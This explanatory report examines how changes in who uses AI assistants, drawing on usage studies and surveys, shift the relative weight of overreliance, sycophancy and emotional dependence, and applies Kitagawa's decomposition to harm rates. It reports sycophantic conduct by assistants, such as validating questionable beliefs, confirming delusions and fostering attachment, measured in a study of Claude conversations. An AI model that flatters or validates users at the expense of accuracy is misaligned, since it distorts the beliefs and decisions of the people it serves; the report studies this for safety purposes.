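# How changes in who uses AI assistants change which safety failures matter

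## Who uses AI assistants and how that has changed

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that a company builds on a large language model and offers to the public. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask in ordinary language for things like a recipe, a piece of code or advice about a quarrel with a sister, and the assistant replies in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 it had reached about a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion. The earliest users were a much narrower group. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes them as disproportionately young, male, highly educated, highly paid, based in the United States and focused on technology. The change since then matters for safety because a bad answer that is harmless to one reader can seriously harm another.

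Before the public sees an assistant, companies shape it by training it on people's ratings and by testing it. A model that has only learned to predict the next words of a text makes a poor assistant, so the company asks people to compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. It uses these ratings to train a preference model, which predicts the answer people would choose, and then rewards the assistant for answers that score well. Staff and outside testers then test the model with questions that have known answers, requests it ought to refuse, and long conversations in which another language model plays the user. If the results are bad, the company trains the model further or adds safeguards.

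Rating and testing both build in assumptions about the user. Raters choose answers that suit them, and testers write requests they can think of. A deployment-distribution shift is a change in an assistant's users, requests or settings from those it was built and tested on. Such a shift can make a problem that was rare in testing common in use, even if the model stays the same.

Three failures depend heavily on who is using the assistant:

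- Overreliance is acting on an assistant's output when it is wrong and checking would have been warranted. Someone asks whether a cold remedy is safe with their blood pressure tablets, gets a confident and mistaken yes, and takes both without asking a pharmacist.
- Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Someone describes a plan to put their savings into a café on a street with four cafés, and the assistant praises their courage.
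- Emotional dependence is reliance on an assistant for emotional needs to the point of distress without it or loss of other support. Someone talks to an assistant every evening, stops returning friends' calls, and panics when the service goes down.

The requests in these examples are ordinary, and nobody is trying to trick the model. The risk of harm depends on what the person knows, what other information they have and what state they are in. A programmer usually discovers bad code by running it, but the person with the blood pressure tablets has no similarly easy way to check the answer.

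### The first users and the NBER study

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the standard account of how people adopt new technology, sorts them by how soon they do so: innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. People who adopt early tend to have more money, more education and more patience with things that break. What a company learns from its first users, who went looking for an unfinished product, may therefore not hold for people who start using it after their colleagues and children have.

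The main record of how ChatGPT's users have changed is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Several of its seven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave the team access to internal data. The team drew a random sample of messages that logged-in adults on consumer plans had sent from May 2024 to the middle of 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the sample size as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives it as 1.5 million conversations. A language model sorted the messages, which no person read, by topic, by whether they concerned paid work, and by whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was expressing something. According to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), the team checked the method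 against human classifications and ran it on WildChat, a public database of chats that users had volunteered.

The researchers estimated the balance of men and women from users' first names. In the first months after the launch, about 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names. OpenAI reports that typically feminine names made up 37% of those the researchers could classify by January 2024, and 52% by July 2025. First names are a poor guide to anyone's risk of overreliance or dependence, so these figures are mainly useful for showing how fast the user population changed. A group whose gender balance shifted this much in about two and a half years has probably changed in other ways that nobody measured.

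What people use ChatGPT for also changed. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew about eightfold.

Non-work messages have grown partly because new users arrived, but mostly because people who already had accounts began to use them for more of their lives. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) reports that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages took place within cohorts (users grouped by when they signed up). Later cohorts do send a larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones, but the differences are fairly small, and non-work messages are the majority in every cohort. A rise in some failure between 2024 and 2026 could therefore come from new users or from new habits among existing users.

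Conversation topics give a first idea of which failures could become more common. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Between July 2024 and July 2025, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages. A wrong answer to such a request can mislead someone who doesn't check it, so the scope for overreliance has widened. The United Nations University summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%. But people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is around 50 million. Topic labels are also a poor measure of emotional need, since a person can rely on an assistant for emotional support while nominally asking about sleep or how to word a text message.

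Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, and the share seeking technical help of any kind fell from nearly 12% to about 5% in a year. Some of this decline happened because less technical people began using AI assistants, and some probably because programmers moved to specialised coding tools that the study didn't cover. That move would make the remaining users look less technical even if nobody new had joined.

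### What has changed since 2025

In February 2026 OpenAI turned this research into a regular series of public statistics called OpenAI Signals. OpenAI (2026) describes the series as aggregated data on how adoption, age, region, work use and topics change over time. The later releases extend the NBER findings.

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, people over 35 sent a growing share of ChatGPT messages in almost every country, according to OpenAI. The share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia but fell in Singapore. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 still have the largest share. In the NBER sample, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from users who had stated an age.

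OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese gained share fastest.

According to the same release, relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in countries with a low score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The NBER study had already found that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But a country can have fast relative growth and still have few users, as when use triples from 1% to 3% of adults. In early 2026, Haiti rose nine places in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person, from 91st to 82nd.

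New users in a poor country are not necessarily poor themselves. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, observes in its March Economic Index report that users in poorer countries sometimes bring more complex tasks than users in rich ones, because early adopters still dominate where adoption is low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which shares its main title with the NBER paper, examines such users more closely. The study paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations, after a program on each participant's own machine had removed names and contact details. The participants came from an online platform for small paid tasks. Two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. They were digitally literate by definition, and Roy Chowdhury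 and Garimella say that they don't represent their countries.

Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. The histories follow the same people over time, and they show this increase within individual users as well as in the totals, which agrees with the NBER finding on cohorts. The levels aren't comparable, because the NBER study counted messages, of which 11% were expressive, rather than conversations. The increase is important because flattery and attachment are likely to matter most in expressive use.

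Claude's users are at an earlier stage. Coding and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, in February 2026, but Anthropic found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in the three months from November 2025. Anthropic interprets this as a standard adoption curve, in which early users favour a few high-value tasks such as coding and later users ask about sports results, products and home repairs. It also reports that rising sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. The average hourly wage of American workers who do the kinds of task that people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 to $47.90.

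The seven-point rise in personal use probably overstates the change. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations over the same period, and Anthropic attributes some of that drop to winter holidays. If work, coursework and personal use cover all conversations, then work stayed at 46% and personal use rose by as much as coursework fell. When coursework is excluded from both months, personal use rises from about 43% to about 48% of the remaining conversations. That is still a fast change for three months, but two samples this close together are weak evidence of a trend.

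### Counting people

OpenAI and Anthropic count activity on their own products, while surveys count people, including those who use a rival product or none. The best recent US survey is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covered 5,119 adults in February 2026.

| Age | Ever use chatbots, 2024 | Ever use chatbots, 2026 | Use chatbots daily, 2026 | Read AI search summaries, 2026 |
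|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 38% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 24% | 60% |

Chatbot use rose in every age group, with the largest percentage-point gains among people aged 30 to 64. The share of people 65 and over who use chatbots almost doubled, but more than three quarters still don't use them. Younger adults are still much more likely to use them. Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys, so small differences deserve little weight.

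These rates of use within each age group allow only a rough estimate of the age mix of users, which is what matters for the safety question. About 20% of American adults are under 30, 34% are 30 to 49, and the other 46% are split about evenly between 50 to 64 and 65 and over. Weighted by those shares, the rates imply that people 50 and over went from about 25% of chatbot users in 2024 to about 31% in 2026, and people 65 and over from about 8% to about 11%. American users have become modestly older on average, and most are still under 50.

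Figures for older people also depend heavily on what a survey counts as AI. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, reports that AI use in this age group rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) cites an AARP figure of 9% for 2023. But only 19% of respondents in the 2025 survey used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults over 50 had used AI of some kind, a category so broad that one respondent mentioned Netflix recommendations. The 19% figure is the most relevant of these to overreliance on a chatbot's advice, and Pew's more recent survey suggests that it has since risen.

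### What the counts leave out

The OpenAI age series measures shares of messages, which can change differently from shares of users. Suppose a hundred people under 35 send ten messages a day each and a hundred people over 35 send two each. The older group makes up half of the users but sends a sixth of the messages. If its members get used to the product and start sending four a day, their share of messages rises to two sevenths, even though nobody has joined. OpenAI found a similar increase in a sample of new accounts, where people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The growing message share of people over 35 could therefore mean more older users, more messages from each older user, or both. Pew's figures show that there are more older users, at least in the United States.

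Whether it is better to count messages or people depends on the failure. Emotional dependence probably grows with heavy use, so message counts help show who is exposed to it. A wrong answer about a medicine can do harm in a single message, so the number of people asking matters more. Pew's survey implies that about 30% of chatbot users aged 65 and over use them daily, against 47% of users under 30, so message counts will tend to underrepresent older people who rarely ask.

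Ages in the OpenAI data are self-reported, and the series leaves out users who gave no age. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* raises the possibility that younger users are more willing to state their age, which would inflate the 46% figure for people aged 18 to 25. The data also exclude people who opted out of having their conversations used for training and users who declared an age under 18, though a fifteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen counts as a young adult. Pew and AARP surveyed only adults, so none of these sources measures use by minors, who are among the users safety researchers worry about most.

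Some work use is missing as well. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers personal accounts but not enterprise accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The NBER study also left out people who use ChatGPT without logging in. UNU lists this among the study's limits, along with errors by the automatic classifier, which are more likely in nuanced or multilingual conversations.

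Researchers outside the companies often have to use public collections of chats, where the bias is larger. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations and reached the model through an unusual website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that this kind of self-selection skews such collections towards technical users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that 61.1% of conversations in the Australian part of WildChat concerned work, against 37.3% in the worldwide OpenAI Signals data. Some of this gap may reflect differences between Australia and the rest of the world, or between the periods the two datasets cover, rather than self-selection. But a safety test that samples conversations from WildChat may represent an assistant's early users better than its present ones.

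### Older, more vulnerable, less skeptical

Usage data can test whether the new users of AI assistants are older, but not whether they are more vulnerable or less skeptical. People often treat these three separate claims as one when they discuss the new users.

Usage data and surveys both give limited support to the claim that later users of AI assistants are older. Pew's figures imply a modest shift in the United States. OpenAI's data on the share of messages from each age group suggest a similar shift in most countries, with exceptions in Southeast Asia. The worldwide shift may be smaller than the American figures suggest, because use is growing fastest in poorer countries, where populations tend to be young. Very young adults are still by far the heaviest users of the most popular assistant.

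Vulnerability means circumstances that make harm from the same answer likelier or worse, such as acute distress, isolation, illness, poverty or cognitive decline. None of the usage series records these for individual users. OpenAI has separately estimated how many users show signs of distress, but Signals covers age groups, names, places, languages and topics. The claim that later users are more vulnerable is therefore an inference. As adoption spreads, users come to resemble the whole population, so the share of vulnerable users has to rise if the first users were healthier, richer and better connected than average. That premise is plausible for poverty and illness, given how educated and well paid the early users were, but much weaker for loneliness and distress. Young, technically minded people can be lonely too, and some may have taken up chatbots early for that reason. In Pew's survey,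 adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support most often, so age is a poor substitute for the missing data.

The claim about skepticism is the hardest to test, partly because people can be skeptical of different things. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Yet the younger group uses chatbots almost three times as often, so people can evidently think badly of a technology and still use it every day. Doubting a particular answer when about to act on it is what protects someone from overreliance, and Pew's question about society doesn't measure that.

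Many older adults are wary of AI. In AARP's study, 39% of people over 50 said they do not trust AI to give accurate information or perform tasks reliably, and 51% considered it insecure or unsafe. These percentages include people who don't use AI, who may well be the most distrustful, so they don't show what older users think. Rogers's theory describes the late majority as skeptical people who adopt a technology only after most others have. With 49% of American adults already using chatbots, many of the next users may fit that description. But people who were slow to adopt chatbots could still believe their answers without checking them.

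There is better evidence for concern about older people's inexperience with AI than about their attitudes toward it. Among adults over 50, 42% call themselves beginners with AI and 8% call themselves advanced or expert. Pew found that 6% of people 65 and over are extremely or very confident in using chatbots, against 31% of those under 30, and press reports have repeated that contrast. Most of it arises because few older people use chatbots. Among users only, the figures are about 26% and 48%. Low confidence could make people check answers more or defer to them more. It is hard to tell which from usage logs, because they contain the question and the answer but rarely what the person did next. Anthropic's comparison of new and long-standing users is somewhat more informative, since it looks at how people work with the answers they get.

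### People who meet AI without choosing it

Everything so far concerns people who chose to open a chatbot. Many others encounter the same technology in products they already use. Search engines now show short AI-written summaries above their results, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp have built-in assistants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their data exclude people who use AI mainly in these ways. OpenAI Signals also excludes them because it covers only messages within ChatGPT.

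In the United States, this group is large and older than the population of chatbot users. Pew found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results and 49% use chatbots. The two figures are close among adults under 30, at 72% and 66%, but further apart among those 65 and over, at 38% and 23%. Another 14% of the older group were not sure whether they read AI summaries. Search summaries and similar built-in features may become the usual way for older people to encounter AI, because those AARP surveyed preferred AI inside tools they already have to new stand-alone products.

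People hardly self-select into using AI that is built into search engines and messaging apps. Someone who opens ChatGPT has decided to consult an AI system and has probably heard that it makes mistakes, but someone who searches for a drug's side effects may not notice that a model wrote the paragraph at the top. The main risk for readers of these summaries is overreliance, since a single summary with no conversation offers little opportunity for flattery or companionship. An assistant inside a messaging app does hold conversations, alongside people's chats with family and friends, and could produce any of the three failures. No published usage series describes the people who would be affected.

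## How a change in users changes the amount of harm

The number of people an assistant harms depends on how many people use it, who they are and how often each kind of user comes to harm. A company can halve the risk for every kind of user and still see the overall harm rate stay about the same, because new users are more at risk than existing ones. A demographer set out the standard version of this arithmetic in the 1950s to compare death rates.

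### The overall harm rate

Divide users into groups that don't overlap, such as age bands, or people who live alone and people who don't. Let $s_g$ be the share of users who belong to group $g$, and let $r_g$ be the rate at which some failure harms members of that group over a fixed period, such as a year. The overall harm rate is then

$$R = \sum_g s_g \, r_g$$

and among $N$ users the number harmed is $N \times R$. The overall rate is an average of the group rates in which bigger groups count for more, so a group can account for much of the harm either because its rate is high or because it is large.

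The same multiplication works for topics of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic nevertheless chose to work on relationships, because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships made up 3%, a third of the 9% that were sycophantic across all topics.

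### Splitting a change into two parts

The overall rate of harm can change because each group's share of users changes, because the rates within groups change, or both. In 1955, the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate these two effects. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two death rates came from differences in age. A town with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a town with many students, even if its death rate is lower at every age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the method's history and gives the formula.

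Take one group, with share $s_1$ and rate $r_1$ in an early period and $s_2$ and $r_2$ in a later one. Its contribution to the overall rate changes by $s_2 r_2 - s_1 r_1$, which can also be written as

$$s_2 r_2 - s_1 r_1 = (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} + \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms $s_2 r_1$ and $s_1 r_2$ cancel. Adding up all the groups gives Kitagawa's decomposition, where $\Delta$ means the change between the periods and a bar means the average of the two:

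$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_g \Delta s_g \, \bar{r}_g}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{s}_g \, \Delta r_g}_{\text{rate effect}}$$

The composition effect is the part of the change in harm that comes from changes in each group's share of users, and the rate effect is the part that comes from changes in harm rates within groups.

In an invented example, an assistant starts with 100 million users, of whom 5% are at high risk of emotional dependence. It grows to a billion users, of whom 15% are at high risk. Meanwhile, the company improves the model and halves the rate of dependence in both groups.

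| | Early users | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Low-risk share | 95% | 85% |
| High-risk share | 5% | 15% |
| Low-risk rate, per 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| High-risk rate, per 10,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Overall rate, per 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.85 |
| Number harmed | 39,000 | 385,000 |

The low-risk share fell by 0.10 and the average low-risk rate was 1.5, which contributes −0.15 to the composition effect. The high-risk share rose by 0.10 and the average high-risk rate was 30, which contributes +3.00. The composition effect is +2.85. The rate effect is −2.90, with 0.90 × −1 = −0.90 from the low-risk group and 0.10 × −20 = −2.00 from the high-risk group. The two effects nearly cancel, so the overall rate falls by only 0.05.

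The company's work halved the harm, since 770,000 people would have become dependent at the old rates, but the overall rate barely reflects this. Even so, almost ten times as many people are now harmed as before, which the halved rates alone don't show. The increase comes from growth in the number of users. If the change in $N \times R$ is split by the same averaging method, the larger number of users adds 348,750 cases and the slightly lower overall rate removes 2,750. High-risk users also make up a larger share of the people harmed, rising from about half (20,000 of 39,000) to more than three quarters (300,000 of 385,000).

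The size of each effect depends partly on the choice of weights. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that separates out the interaction between changed shares and changed rates. If both effects use the early figures as weights, the example gives +3.80 for composition, −1.95 for rates and −1.90 for the interaction. The interaction is large because the halved rate applies to a high-risk group whose share has tripled. Averaging the weights splits the interaction equally between the two effects.

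Machine-learning researchers use a version of the same split to find why a model performs worse in a new setting. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides the change in a model's average error into covariate shift, meaning a different mix of cases, and outcome shift, meaning different results for the same kind of case. It weights the change in mix by the old error rates and the change in error rates by the new mix. For the dependence example, this gives +3.80 for the change in mix and −3.85 for the change in error rates. In every version of the split, the new users raised the overall rate and the better model lowered it, but the numbers can be compared only if the weights are the same.

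### How the most common failure can change

Suppose the company doesn't change the model, so the rates of dependence stay at 2 and 40 per 10,000. Suppose the model also sometimes suggests a faulty command that deletes the user's files. The people at low risk of dependence are mostly technical and run many commands, so 5 in 10,000 of them lose files. The people at high risk rarely run commands, so only 1 in 10,000 of them loses files.

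| Failure, per 10,000 users | Low-risk rate | High-risk rate | Overall, early users | Overall, later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost files | 5 | 1 | 4.80 | 4.40 |
| Emotional dependence | 2 | 40 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

Lost files are more common than dependence among the early users, but dependence is far more common among the later users, even though the model treats each kind of user exactly as it did before. Dependence becomes the more common failure once the high-risk group passes about 7% of users. A safety team that set its priorities by the early figures would have been right at the time, but it could not learn from testing the model alone that those priorities had become wrong.

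These figures measure the number of cases, but not their severity. A team that considered one case of dependence twice as bad as one loss of files would have put dependence first from the start, since twice 3.9 is more than 4.80. Severity can also differ between groups. For example, the same bad advice can make one person lose an afternoon and another lose their savings. A fuller calculation would multiply each group's rate by the average severity of harm in that group, but nobody has good figures for severity.

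### Choosing groups and units

The calculation requires measurable groups, and its result depends on which groups are chosen. If a company groups its users by age and the share of lonely people rises within every age band, the harm rate in each band can rise even though no individual's risk has changed. The company would then record a rate effect. Health researchers have the same problem. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, uses a regression form of Kitagawa's method and notes that the part not explained by composition includes the contribution of unobserved factors. A rate effect is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

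New groups of users pose a different problem because they have no earlier harm rate to compare with. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes this point about models in general. It compares outcomes only for the kinds of case that appear in both the old and new data, and counts movement into and out of that shared range separately. People who first meet an assistant inside a messaging app may be a new group. A company could estimate their share of users from its records, but it would have to measure their harm rate for the first time.

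An average can also hide a serious change in one group. Singh and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. A doctor who dismisses the two-point difference could miss a much larger drop among a small group of patients.

Shares and rates also have to use the same unit, and the choice of unit can change a figure severalfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, but only 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The share of users is expected to be higher, because someone who shows signs of attachment in only a few messages still counts fully as a user, while their other messages lower the share of messages. The number of people at risk has to be calculated from the share of users.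 With a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people. Multiplying a billion users by 0.03% would give 300,000, which is wrong because 0.03% is a share of messages.

### What Anthropic measured in Claude conversations

To apply the formula to a real assistant, researchers need to know how often things go wrong for different kinds of user or conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to measure this for harms to people's judgment in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

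The study measures disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them through the television, call a partner "toxic" when the user has asked who is in the right, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. The researchers also measured four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, reliance and dependency, and authority projection, which means treating the assistant as a superior whose judgment outranks one's own.

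These categories partly overlap with the three failures. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs. The scales for attachment and for reliance and dependency come close to measuring emotional dependence. Overreliance is harder to see in a transcript.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each on all seven scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. On the vulnerability scale, a user who is under some stress but coping well is rated mild, and one in acute crisis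 or immediate danger is rated severe. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
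| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are a small share of conversations but can still be numerous. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. These figures assume that other assistants and their users resemble Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies because models behave differently and attract different people.

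The 1 in 300 figure is among the few published measurements of vulnerability in actual use, but it counts conversations rather than users. Someone in crisis who starts ten conversations in a week can be counted ten times. The classifier also relies on what people disclose, so it misses anyone in crisis who asks only for help with a spreadsheet. The later Anthropic study of personal guidance avoided counting users repeatedly by filtering its sample of a million conversations to about 639,000 from unique users.

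### Rates by topic and by user

Topic makes a large difference. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness and those about society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. (A chart in Anthropic's own summary shows slightly higher rates for the riskier topics, including about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle.)

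With rates this different, a moderate change in what people talk about could noticeably raise the overall rate. The study's counts imply that between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, depending on how often the kinds occur together. If 10% of all conversations moved from software to relationships, and the rate within each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by up to 0.8 percentage points. A rise of 0.8 points would increase the overall rate by about 40% to 90%. Claude's users have been moving towards personal topics, but far from all of that movement has been towards relationships.

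The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also mostly rose with the severity of each of the four amplifying factors, most clearly for vulnerability and for reliance and dependency. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common where the amplifying factors were more severe, and authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations.

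This supports the idea that some users are at much higher risk than others, as in the invented example, but it may overstate the difference. The same model rated both the amplifying factors and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript, and the scales partly overlap. For example, a user who tells Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance" meets the description of severe distortion of value judgments and would probably score for authority projection too. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the rating scheme. An independent measure of vulnerability, such as a questionnaire users fill in before they start, would avoid this.

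### Objections to the measure

The most basic objection is that the potential for harm isn't actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare an assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their illness. This gives the doctor great potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't do so. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to word a difficult message may get one that expresses exactly what they meant.

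Signs of actual disempowerment are much rarer. The study found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no cases of distorted value judgments. That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and one in fifty of those with similar potential to distort actions. The researchers regard these figures as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so. People who have adopted a false belief also usually don't know it is false. The true rate of harm could be well above the figures for actual disempowerment and well below those for potential, and transcripts alone can't narrow the range much.

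A related objection is that handing over a decision can be good for the person who does it. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that many proposed measures of society's gradual loss of control to AI don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. The Claude study improves on a simple count of usage because its scales account for how the assistant answers and whether the user keeps control. But the severe level for distorted actions covers anyone who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". That could describe both someone who has lost the ability to decide and someone with a disability who is managing better than before.

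The classifier also makes mistakes. To check it, a person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. That is accurate enough to compare topics that differ by a factor of ten, but not to establish a rate as low as 1 in 1,300, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the classifier had wrongly given the severe rating to just 1 in 150 of the conversations it examined, nearly two thirds of those 1,140 would be false positives, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Its known errors include flagging many conversations for authority projection in which the user played the master and Claude the servant, the reverse of what the scale was meant to find.

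In a separate test, the screening model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The study's comparisons between topics are therefore more reliable than its exact rates. Those rates also describe the Claude models of late 2025, mainly Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

### The rise from 2024 to 2025

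Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't repeat their December measurement for earlier months. Instead, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 from each full month, and ran the same classifiers on all of them.

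Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Vulnerability increased most among the amplifying factors, appearing at the moderate level in about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. Signs of actually distorted beliefs rose to about 1% by August, then partly declined. These levels can't be compared with those from the December sample, because people tend to rate conversations that went notably well or badly.

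The six topics with the most disempowerment potential, including mental health and personal relationships, all became more common among rated conversations, while software development became less common. This change in topics raised the overall rate, but the rates within those six topics rose too, so Kitagawa's composition effect and rate effect were both positive. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the changing mix of topics can't explain the whole increase.

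The rest of the increase didn't necessarily come from the model, because the comparison groups conversations by topic, and the people who discuss a topic can change. Suppose that 10% of relationship conversations come from isolated users, whose rate is 20%, and that the rate for other users is 5%. The rate for the topic is then 6.5%. If isolated users later account for 30% of these conversations, the rate for the topic rises to 9.5%, even though the rate for each kind of user stays the same. Growth in risky topics doesn't necessarily mean that the users changed either, since it could come from existing users, as most of the growth in personal use of ChatGPT did.

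The researchers considered several explanations and couldn't choose between them. Claude's users, or those who rate conversations, may now include more vulnerable people. Or the same people may have become more willing to talk about their problems as they got used to the assistant. That would raise measured vulnerability even if nobody's circumstances had changed. It could also put people at more risk, because advice about a marriage can do more harm than advice about a spreadsheet. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives have become harder, because they see no reason to expect a clear trend in vulnerability across the population.

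The kinds of conversations people choose to rate may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about code that didn't work and 50 conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 200 of the complaints, the same 50 conversations are out of 800, and their share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Something like this may have happened, since positive ratings rose from 76% to 84% of all ratings over the period.

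New models could also be responsible. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and a model that validates people more readily would raise the rate within every topic. But the increase built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. The causes may also reinforce each other, because a model that is better at personal conversation attracts people who want personal conversation.

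### Data that would separate the causes

The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers analysed single conversations without following users from one to the next. They couldn't tell a new user from an existing one who had started to confide in Claude. Grouping users by when they signed up, as the NBER study did, would help. If the rate rose among people who had joined by 2024 and kept using Claude, new users couldn't be the whole cause. If it stayed flat among those people while each new group started at a higher rate, a change in who uses Claude would be the most likely explanation.

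To rule out a change in who gives ratings, the company would need a random sample of all conversations every month. To tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more open about their vulnerability, it would need information from outside the conversations, such as a short survey repeated with the same users. If their answers about loneliness or distress stayed the same while the classifier detected more vulnerability in their conversations, they had become more open.

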